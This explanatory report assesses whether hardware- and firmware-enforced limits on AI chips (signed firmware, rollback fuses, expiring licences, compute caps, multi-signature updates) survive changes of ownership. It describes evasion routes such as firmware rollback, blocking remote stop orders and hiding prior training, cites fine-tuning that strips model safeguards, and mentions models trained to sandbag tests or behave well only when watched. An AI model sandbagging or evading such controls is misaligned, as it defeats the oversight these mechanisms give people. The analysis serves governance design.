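# Do Hardware-Locked Safety Constraints Survive a Change of Developers?

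## What a hardware lock is and who can change it

A hardware lock is a limit on what a device will do, enforced by the device's circuits or by its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. A limit in firmware is a lock only if the device runs nothing but firmware digitally signed by an approved party. Otherwise, anyone could load a version without the limit. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose chip has mechanisms that keep unauthorised applications off the phone. Proposals for AI apply the same technique to accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. A lock might cap the size of a training run, restrict how many chips can work together, or stop a chip when its permission expires.

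AI chips stay in use for years. In that time, the engineers who wrote the firmware may leave, the company may change owners, and the chips may end up in another firm's building. Whether the lock survives these events depends largely on who can change it.

Much of the demand for such locks comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip once it leaves the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Chips that stopped working without a current permission would have been worth far less to the buyer.

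The other motive is to support agreements between states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that major states will not restrain their own AI industries without credible assurance that rivals are doing the same, and that ordinary inspection would expose too many secrets. They propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a sealed module with its own processor that checks or limits how an AI chip is used. The module could show that a model was trained with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model, or it could block training beyond that amount.

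Very few AI hardware locks exist as products. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms for feasibility and placed hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes enforcement as still largely confined to policy proposals. However, the components of such a lock, including signature checks, one-way version counters and signed status reports, already ship in data-centre chips for ordinary security reasons. Most of what anyone can know about how durable an AI lock would be comes from how those components behave.

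### How a chip comes to refuse an instruction

A digital signature uses two numbers, a signing key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone can check that signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. A chip that checks signatures therefore needs only the public key, so an attacker who reads the key out of the chip learns nothing secret.

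Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, sets out the order:

1. Power comes on, and the processor runs a small program in read-only memory. The factory formed this program in the silicon and nobody can rewrite it. It is the root of trust, the part of the device from which all later checks start.
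2. The program copies the first piece of firmware into memory inside the chip, along with the public key that came with it. Copying first prevents an attacker from swapping the file between the check and the run.
3. The program computes a hash of that public key (a short fingerprint, different for any other key) and compares it with a hash in the chip's fuses. A fuse is a bit that someone can write once and never reset. The manufacturer burned this one in before the chip went into service.
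4. If the two hashes match, the program uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If the signature is good the firmware runs, and it checks the next piece in the same way.

A failed check need not ruin the device, because the specification requires a recovery route that also checks signatures. It also recommends two layers of keys. The key in the fuses verifies only a list of other keys, which verify the firmware. The most valuable signing key can then stay offline nearly all the time.

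None of these steps examines what the firmware does. A valid signature shows that the key-holder (whoever can currently sign firmware or licences for the device) approved the file. The limit itself is ordinary code inside that file. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a worked design for one such limit, an operating licence. This is a signed, expiring permission, and the chip stops or slows down without it. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. The firmware checks that the licence is for this chip, that its serial number is higher than any already used, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the licence as spent and counts down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops computing until a new licence arrives. Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup>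 cycles, which last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

An operator (whoever has the device and runs it, with or without a signing key) might try to escape the limit by reinstalling firmware from before the limit existed, which still has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this by refusing any version below a minimum stored in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how this works in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips whose founding companies, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), are AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Each increase in the minimum burns one more fuse, so a counter of 32 fuses allows 32 increases. The minimum can never be lowered, and a new owner inherits its current value.

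But the minimum does not rise automatically with every release. In the specification's own example, a chip running version 10 may have a minimum of 7, so it will still accept versions 7 to 9. If a training cap first appeared in version 8, an operator could remove it by going back to version 7, until a later release raised the minimum. Caliptra also has a separate fuse that turns off rollback protection. The specification forbids setting it on production devices, and anyone relying on a lock should confirm that nobody has. A vendor's documentation may not make clear whether rollback is blocked. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a return from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" in Secure AI mode, which is weaker than a fuse that makes the return impossible.

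Rollback protection also does not block new firmware that removes the cap. Such a release passes every check described so far if it has a higher version number and the key-holder's signature.

Outsiders can find out which release a chip is running through attestation, in which the device signs a statement identifying its firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual method. Each stage of the start-up hashes the next stage before handing over control, and the device stores the hashes and signs them with its own secret key. An outsider then compares the hashes with those of known firmware. In the Caliptra design from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the statement also covers the owner's key, so outsiders can detect a change of owner. Petrie wants the statement to include the rollback minimum as well, because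 a regulator has to know both that the chip runs the licensing firmware today and that it can no longer run anything older.

Current AI chips have much of this, but not uniformly, so the features have to be confirmed model by model. NVIDIA says its data-centre processors have had firmware authentication since the V100 and that its Hopper generation added an on-chip root of trust with attested start-up. Petrie concluded from the product brief for the H100, a Hopper chip, that it had the most important features for a licensing lock. According to the brief, an extra security chip called the CEC provides secure boot and rollback protection. But according to an NVIDIA customer notice, some products come with the CEC's functions removed. These keep secure boot and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation and key revocation, the ability to cancel a compromised key. A lock on such a product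 might work as designed, but a regulator elsewhere would have no firmware attestation to check.

### Circuit, firmware or setting

CNAS defines hardware-enabled mechanisms broadly, as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that assist with governance. The definition covers limits that vary widely in how permanent they are.

Some limits would sit in the circuit, where nobody can alter them after manufacture. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator, each controlling an operation the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100. Each block's allowance of operations starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. The public key is part of the wiring, so not even the manufacturer can substitute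 another. The circuit permanently requires a licence, but whoever holds the matching signing key decides which chips get one. This permanence has a drawback, because, as Bartock and colleagues note, nobody can patch a mistake in a truly immutable root of trust.

Other limits sit in signed firmware, and a key-holder can replace them. In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, the firmware file contains the regulator's public key, and only the chip manufacturer's signature protects it. The manufacturer could therefore sign a new file with a different regulator's key, or with none. A key-holder can also adjust the numbers in some limits by sending a signed update. CNAS describes one such limit, a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which the exporter could tighten or loosen as methods of AI development change.

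A setting that the operator can change is not a lock by the definition above. One example is NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which isolates and encrypts the data on a chip. In the set-up that NVIDIA outlines for the H100, the processors are configured for that mode before they are attested. Attestation can prove to a customer that the mode is on, but it does not oblige the operator to leave it on. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes the same point about monitoring software that runs in a protected part of the processor. The software can produce a record that is hard to fake, but the developer can still run other software without the monitoring.

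Most proposed AI safety locks are signed firmware, including the licensing scheme and the flexHEG rulebook. The rulebook's firmware would be updatable, and its controller could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. One reason to use firmware is that it is faster to deploy. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a firmware licence would take about three months to prototype and six to make robust, whereas Petrie and Aarne estimated that purpose-built circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development. The other reason is that nobody knows which rule will make sense in five years. An updatable lock can be adjusted as the risk changes, but an update can also remove it.

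Signatures and fuses guard against bad files but do much less against someone who opens the casing. A tamper-evident device shows marks of physical interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-responding device reacts to interference by erasing its keys or disabling itself; in the flexHEG proposal, it could blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the AI chip. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, on the model of international nuclear inspections. Petrie and Aarne agree where the aim is to verify what a chip has done, and think a tamper-evident casing would probably be quicker and simpler to build. But they want a tamper response wherever the guarantee concerns future use. Their distinction seems right for a lock, since a training cap is a guarantee about future use. Tamper evidence protects the cap only if somebody inspects the chips and the operator has reason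 to fear the result.

### Three successors

In a hypothetical case that combines features of the proposals above, Firm A designs AI chips and sells 10,000 of them to Firm B, the operator. The chips' firmware limits how much computation any one training run can use. Firm A, not Firm B, holds the signing key.

Whether the cap will survive a change of developers involves three questions about this sale. Each needs a separate answer because a safeguard against one successor may be useless against another.

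The people who control the signing key may change, for example if Firm A's security team resigns or a competitor buys the company. The key stays the same, so the chips cannot detect the change and will accept whatever the new team signs, including a release with no cap. Fuses, rollback protection and signature checks don't prevent this, because they all enforce the key-holder's decisions. Petrie counts a single employee who produces altered firmware among the threats to the licensing design. Protection has to come from rules about how the key is used, such as k-of-n approval, under which a change needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties.

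A new operator may take over the chips without the key. Firm B is in this position from the day of delivery, as is anyone to whom it resells. Such an operator cannot sign firmware, but it has the devices and a strong incentive to look for an old firmware version or a weak casing. The technical checks were designed to stop this kind of operator. However, the Open Compute Project's specification requires that secure boot permit "complete transfer of ownership or control of the device", for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. On a chip that follows this rule strictly, the sale could make Firm B the key-holder. Caliptra's firmware carries two signatures, the vendor's and the owner's. Where the chip enforces both, Firm B could reject Firm A's updates but could not remove the cap alone.

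The next designer decides whether the next version of the product has the lock. That designer may be Firm A under new management, or a rival, and is not bound by the fuses in the first 10,000 chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that their own proposal has a similar limit when applied to states, because a country that can make chips could gradually leave an agreement by going back to producing ones without the module. Old chips also become less important over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of hardware stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches, or somewhat later if the growth in computing power slows. By then, Firm A's cap could still hold on every chip it sold but have little left to restrain.

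## Establishing what the lock actually limits

Nobody can judge whether a lock still works under a new owner without knowing what it limits. A testable rule names something the chip can measure, a threshold or list to compare it with, and what the chip does if the comparison fails. "The chip is safe" is not such a rule, because no circuit or firmware can test it. The rule for Firm A's chips might be that they stop working on a training run when it reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and these make up nearly all of AI training.) An auditor can check the firmware against that rule before and after the company changes hands.

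### Properties a chip can check

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a lock could limit into four groups: the work done in training and running models, the connections between chips, the chips' location, and whether the chips hold a valid licence. Within the first group, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists counts of operations, limits on the size of the training dataset, and checks on a model's architecture. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a list of permitted models.

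A chip can establish its location by exchanging messages with a server at a known place and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer. The operator could therefore evade a rule against being near a forbidden place, so a workable rule must require the chip to be near an approved one. Ansari cites an estimate that such a scheme would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

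A limit on networking relies on the fact that large training runs need thousands of chips exchanging data very quickly. In the flexHEG design, each module encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Another proposal, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the US export-control agency, would hold traffic below 1 gigabyte a second outside a pre-approved group of chips. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne put the H100's fast link to neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes a second. Such a limit can lose its force without anyone touching it. According to Ansari, start-ups using methods that need far less communication have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. (Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

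A chip with an operating licence checks a signature and an allowance, but someone else decides whether to issue the licence. That decision can depend on anything an inspector can assess, such as the owner's identity or the result of an audit. Petrie and colleagues also consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what reaches the chip and can block a message telling it to stop, but cannot forge a new licence when the old one expires.

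Under a list of permitted models, an authority would sign each model together with its safeguards, and the chip would run only what matched. Changing a single weight changes the model's hash, so the check identifies the model exactly, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. Petrie and colleagues warn that this makes irrevocable approvals risky, because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release.

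### Properties a chip cannot check

A chip has no comparable measurement for honesty or for the purpose of a query. The simplest reason Petrie and colleagues give is that misuse depends on what someone does with a result after it leaves the chip. A search for flaws in a computer system involves the same arithmetic whether the user means to fix the flaws or exploit them. A chip can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable work only where the computations differ. It also has little information about the system around it. The model running on one group of chips may be one part of a larger system, in which other software passes questions and answers between the parts.

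Petrie and colleagues think that many safety properties of the model itself cannot yet be stated precisely enough for a chip to evaluate, especially when the developer is trying to cheat. In the original flexHEG concept, by their co-author David Dalrymple, chips would enforce every rule on their own and report nothing to any authority. The group concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least for early versions.

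The nearest substitute is a test score, which the chip can compare with a threshold. A module could run a standard test at intervals during training and halt training if the model scored too high on a dangerous skill. But a developer can train a model to underperform on such tests, or to behave well only when tested, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. A module might also one day use training records to confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular written set of principles, but the model might still not follow those principles. If a supplier describes a lock as preventing "misuse" or "deception", the buyer should ask what the chip measures.

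### How much of this exists

Ansari's 20 mechanisms come from a review of literature published between 2022 and 2026. Seven are for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. The feasibility scale has four grades. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts that nobody has a clear way to build.

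Eight mechanisms are at least partly deployable:

- cloud providers' billing and usage records
- software that recognises AI training from its pattern of activity
- monitoring of power consumption
- analysis of trade data
- physical inspection
- cloud providers' ability to refuse customers
- export controls
- legal duties to report large training runs

Ansari rates a ninth, control of chipmaking equipment, as partly deployable in the text but only near-term in the summary table. These measures work only as long as people keep inspecting, refusing and reporting, because none of them is a limit inside a chip. Some are also less proven than their grade suggests. The software that recognises AI training reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

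The limits that a chip could impose or check for itself rate lower:

| Limit | What the chip would check | Feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Reply time from a server at a known place | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Computation | Operations counted on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Networking | Which chips it exchanges data with, and how fast | Speculative |
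| Licence | Signature and remaining allowance | Requires R&D where hardware enforces it |
| Permitted models | Hash of the model against a signed list | Not rated separately |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature: on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware-embedded enforcement. This slightly overstates the ratings. All three are rated as requiring R&D, but the lowest rating goes to on-chip networking limits and to schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start. The ratings are also based on published papers rather than hardware tests. Still, they give a buyer little reason to expect a hard cap soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread.

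### Counting operations across many chips

A cap on computation is the most fully worked-out of these limits, and it shows how much detail a simple rule can require. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has a legal precedent. O'Gara and colleagues note that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than that.

Counting operations on one chip is fairly easy. The H100 already has counters for this, although Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a lock because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. Counting across chips is harder, because thousands of them contribute to one model and pass partial results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip keeps only a running total, B reports 3,000, A adds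 its own 2,000 again, and the count reaches 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a log with a separate entry for every chip. The log is held by a component they call an interlock, which sits on the only path for data into or out of the AI chip. The operator first switches the chip off and on to clear its memory, and the interlock starts a new session with its own count at zero. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log. For each source *s*, the receiving interlock compares its own entry, *L*(*s*), with the incoming one, *M*(*s*), and keeps the higher, max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)). The total is the sum of all the entries. In the example, A ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which makes 3,000 however often the data circulates. At 28 bytes per source, a log covering a million chips is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared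 with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

The total covers all the work that could have influenced a result, with one exception. If a chip makes several attempts at a task and sends on only the best, the total may leave out the operations spent on the others.

A developer could also try to hide earlier operations by saving a half-trained model, resetting the chips and loading the model again as if it were ordinary outside data. The interlock therefore has to restrict incoming data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to do this. An auditor could inspect the data and vouch for its hash. Otherwise, the data must wait until an auditor or a public blockchain can provide proof that its hash existed a set time earlier. The blockchain version looks more durable because it does not depend on a particular auditor staying in business. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without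 a wait, but the log would record them so that they could not build up unnoticed.

In the worked example, a workload halts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its results cannot re-enter for three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. This counts one restart too many, because the first of the ten runs has no wait before it. The nine restarts take at least 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. In general, *n* runs that each take time *r*, with a delay *d* between them, take (*n* − 1)*d* + *nr*.

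A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. Training one model to 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take under ten months without the cap and about three years with it. During the waits, the cluster could train three other models in rotation, so the rule slows the growth of any one model but leaves the total amount of training almost unchanged.

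Developers might also merge separately trained models after the delay. Petrie and colleagues think that combining results outside the locked system is somewhat unlikely to help more than a tenfold increase in computation would, and they recommend setting thresholds conservatively to allow for the possible gain. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, because developers then need less computation to reach a given level of ability.

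### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 proposal from Princeton University, would limit how fast an AI system runs. It assumes that nobody can reliably classify an AI system's behaviour as safe or dangerous, so an all-or-nothing switch is too blunt. The proposed circuits would restrict the chip's memory system by degrees while the chip runs. One control shrinks the cache, a store of recently used data that all the cores share. A second delays requests to the cache, and a third limits its responses. The fourth reduces how many sections of each core's own memory can respond at once.

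The effect depends on what a language model is doing. It first reads the whole prompt, which involves heavy computation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which mostly means waiting for memory. The proposal gives these losses of performance with each resource cut to one-eighth, or the delay raised eightfold:

| Control | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
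| Cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| Cache reply rate | 66% | 19% |
| Access to core memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. Each control would add roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer, which is negligible for a chip of this size. Performance settled at its new level within about 5,000 to 7,000 clock cycles for the last two controls and about 80,000 for cache size. At the modelled clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds given in the paper. Six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, generally slowed much less than the language models, although restricting core memory also hurt one physics-style simulation.

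All of these figures come from a software simulation of an NVIDIA A100, a chip two generations older than NVIDIA's Blackwell line. The researchers used a real A100 only to choose representative workloads, and nobody has built the controls into a chip. The proposal assumes that no attacker can alter the circuits and leaves open how to detect dangerous behaviour.

A more basic weakness of the design as a lock is that the chip runs at full speed until a trigger arrives. A new owner could block an outside trigger, like any other remote order to stop, and keep the chip at full speed. Making the chip run slowly unless it has a current licence would fix this. Even then, the lock would limit only speed. An operator could recover much of the lost output by using more chips, and slowing the chip would not make its answers less harmful.

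### Models built into the circuit

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into a chip's circuits at the factory instead of loading them from memory. It does this for speed, but the design also restricts each chip to one model. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has released publicly. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives HC1's speed as nearly 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and describes a second chip, HC2, for models of about 20 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD, a much larger company, announced a deal on 6 August 2026 to buy Taalas, with completion expected in the fourth quarter if regulators approve.

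The weights are part of the chip's wiring, so even someone with a signing key can't replace them. The model inside existing chips therefore stays the same if the manufacturer is taken over or the chips are resold. Whoever designs the next chip has far more freedom. According to CBINEWS, switching to a different model means changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and Taalas says a new design takes about two months.

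A model's behaviour can change even on the existing chips, where its weights are fixed. Developers often adapt a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix *W*, the adapter adds a correction, so the output becomes *Wx* + *BAx*. *W* can stay in the circuit while the much smaller matrices *A* and *B* are stored in ordinary memory. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16 (the inner dimension that *A* and *B* share), *A* and *B* together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

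Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) implies that Taalas chips accept such adapters, since it describes a new chip as necessary only for larger changes. This is weak evidence, so anyone relying on the fixed model should ask the manufacturer whether the chip loads adapters and, if so, whose signature they need.

A new operator can change the prompts on any chip that answers questions, and can replace the standing instructions in a minute. The operator also controls the surrounding software, including any filter on questions and answers and any tools the model can use. Ansari notes that letting a model reason for longer, or sampling many answers and keeping the best, can greatly change the risk it poses without further training. Both take little time on a very fast chip. At 17,000 tokens a second, HC1 could produce a hundred 500-token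 answers in about three seconds, and separate software could pick the most useful.

Permanence is also a drawback if researchers find a dangerous weakness in the built-in model. The manufacturer cannot retrain the model, so the remaining options are outside filters, possibly an adapter, or a new chip.

### When safeguards can be trained away

Much of the case for hardware limits rests on a weakness of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safeguards with ten adversarial examples, for under $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that safeguards could be removed in a few minutes with a few dozen examples. Closed models have the same problem if the provider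 lets customers fine-tune them, and Qi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on one such model. Gomes argues that neither software safeguards nor restrictions on distribution solve the problem, so control should move to the hardware used to train and run the models.

The first half of this argument is strong. The second half depends on the type of hardware limit, and a cap on computation is close to useless for this purpose. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 8 billion weights on ten examples of 500 tokens, shown ten times each, therefore takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. That is about 40 billion times below a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>, and each chip in the hypothetical cluster above could do it in six seconds. A cap low enough to block this training would block almost all other work on the chip.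 Ansari cites a similar warning that thresholds strict enough to catch attacks using very small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

Gomes's own starting rules do not try to judge behaviour either. Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a threshold and check in regularly, losing some capability if they missed a check-in. The most capable models would be tied to identified installations so that nobody could copy them unnoticed. Gomes says the rules do not restrict what anyone can train. They would help an investigator reconstruct a large training run, but would probably leave no record of a six-second job that removed a model's safeguards.

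A chip that ran only models on a permitted list would do better. A model stripped of its safeguards has different weights, and so a different hash, and the chip would not run it. Petrie and colleagues describe a related option for models whose weights have not yet leaked. The developer encrypts the weights so that only approved modules can read them, and those modules run the model only with its safeguards in place. Neither option stops people who have already downloaded the weights from running them on chips without the lock.

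A strict list would also make an AI chip much less useful. A chip that accepted arbitrary programs could run an unlisted model disguised as something else, so the lock would have to block any substantial work that nobody had approved. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this might suit chips used only to run finished models, with developers applying for licences to do anything else. The lock would still not control a listed model's output, which would depend on its prompt and training. Somebody would also have to maintain the list, because each new or repaired model would need a new signature.

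## Finding out who may lawfully change the lock

A limit that isn't built into the circuit itself lasts only as long as the key-holder wants to keep it. A successor who holds the key can change the limit just as the founder could, because a signature check only verifies that the right key was used.

If a competitor bought Firm A, the new managers could therefore sign a release without the training cap, and Firm B could install it on all 10,000 chips. Nobody would need to break anything, and attestation would accurately report the new version. Removing the cap would require access to the signing key and perhaps a few days of an engineer's time. Only a key-holder could restore the cap, by signing another release.

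*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* notes that most proposals for AI locks are designed to stop people who are not authorised to have the chip. But the buyer of Firm A passes any authorisation check a chip can make. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents with signed, expiring allowances, describes the licence signing key as "the locus of governance authority", and the same is true of the key that signs firmware.

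A contract or statute may forbid the new managers to remove the cap, but the chip cannot enforce either one. Anyone assessing a lock therefore has to find out who can produce a signature that the chip accepts, and then whether the law allows them to use it.

### NVIDIA's mining limit

NVIDIA has lifted a limit on its own products twice, once by accident and once on purpose. In early 2021 its graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. In response, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for the new RTX 3060 card would recognise the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. NVIDIA would also sell miners a separate line of processors that could not display graphics. A driver is software on the owner's computer, so this limit was further from the chip than a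 firmware cap would be. But it relied on the same kind of check, because the card accepted only drivers and start-up firmware with NVIDIA's signature.

Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, NVIDIA released a development driver, number 470.05, without the complete code for limiting mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. NVIDIA said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. The driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. The damage was limited because some of the other anti-mining checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux. But no earlier driver had left the RTX 3060 unrestricted,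 and Smith described the release as a mistake that NVIDIA could never undo.

NVIDIA later restored the limit in driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The repaired driver has a lower version number than the faulty one, so rollback protection that compared version numbers would have continued to accept the faulty driver as the newer of the two. A separate security counter, like the one in Caliptra, avoids this problem as long as someone raises it when the fix is released.

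The company then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", as Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reports. In October 2022 it removed the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that an RTX 3080 Ti's speed at mining a closely related currency rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second when the tester changed the driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) says that NVIDIA left the change out of the release notes, and suggests that the company wanted to clear old stock. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, because Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier and even an unrestricted card could no longer earn enough to cover its electricity. Miners had also found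 several ways round the limit by then.

So the removal did little harm. Because NVIDIA had not changed hands, the case is evidence of what a key-holder can do, but not of what successors tend to do. Outsiders discovered the removal by measuring the cards' speed, but a training cap is much harder to test this way. If each of Firm B's 10,000 chips sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the firm would have to train for about 290 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations and find out whether the cap still worked. An auditor would have to compare the firmware with the previous version instead.

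### The Minuteman launch codes

A working lock can also have a setting that makes it useless. The best-known example is disputed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had put locks on the Minuteman nuclear missiles so that nobody could launch them without a secret code. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that operated the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros, and that everyone knew the combination. He recalled that crews used a checklist to make sure nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. In his account, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than that a safeguard might obstruct an authorised one.

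The Air Force denies this. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to the technical manual in force in June 1973, the code switches were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in the manual of March 1978. The command's declassified history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres, so that crews would need a code from a higher authority.

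The history is the strongest of these documents because it is the command's own account and places the code within the crews' reach until 1977. The claim that the code was all zeros depends on the manual, the missing checklist step and former crew members' memories. On this evidence, Blair's account is better supported than the denial. His explanation of the 1977 change is less settled. The 2004 essay implies that it followed his warnings about terrorists seizing a launch site, but the 2015 paper attributes it to a plan to save money by employing fewer crews and letting one officer sleep on duty.

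In a message titled *The secret code is 00000000*, the security researcher Bellovin (2004) corrects Blair, who had called the locks permissive action links. Those are devices inside a nuclear weapon, separate from the missile's launch controls. They were meant to stop allies or an invading army from using captured weapons, not to restrain American launch officers. Similarly, a lock on an AI chip that stops anyone who seizes the chip may do nothing to restrain the organisation that chooses the lock's code.

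McNamara knew that the locks existed but not how the command had set them. Similarly, Firm A's successors could leave the cap in the firmware but raise the threshold to 10<sup>40</sup> operations, which no computer will reach. So an auditor has to check the values as well as confirm that the mechanism is there.

### Requiring several signatures

The usual protection against a single key-holder is k-of-n approval. Petrie and Aarne set out how a flexHEG module would apply it to an update:

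1. The module's processor computes a hash of the proposed firmware.
2. It goes through the attached signatures one at a time and skips any from a party that is not on its stored list of signers.
3. It also skips a repeat signature from a party that it has already counted.
4. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key.
5. When it has k valid signatures, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it refuses.

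*Governable AI* (2025), a design for a module that enforces signed rules on an AI system, includes the same arrangement and compares it to a parliamentary vote. Each signer's key stays inside a small hardware device, which receives the hash of the rules and returns a signature. The rules can then travel over an insecure channel. Petrie suggests that off-switch circuits could also require several independent bodies to agree before a chip may run.

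Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority of signers to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within a fixed range. Firm A might require all five of its signers to replace the firmware, but only three to move the cap between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The range then matters as much as the number of signers. If it ran up to 10<sup>40</sup>, three signers could effectively abolish the cap without replacing the firmware.

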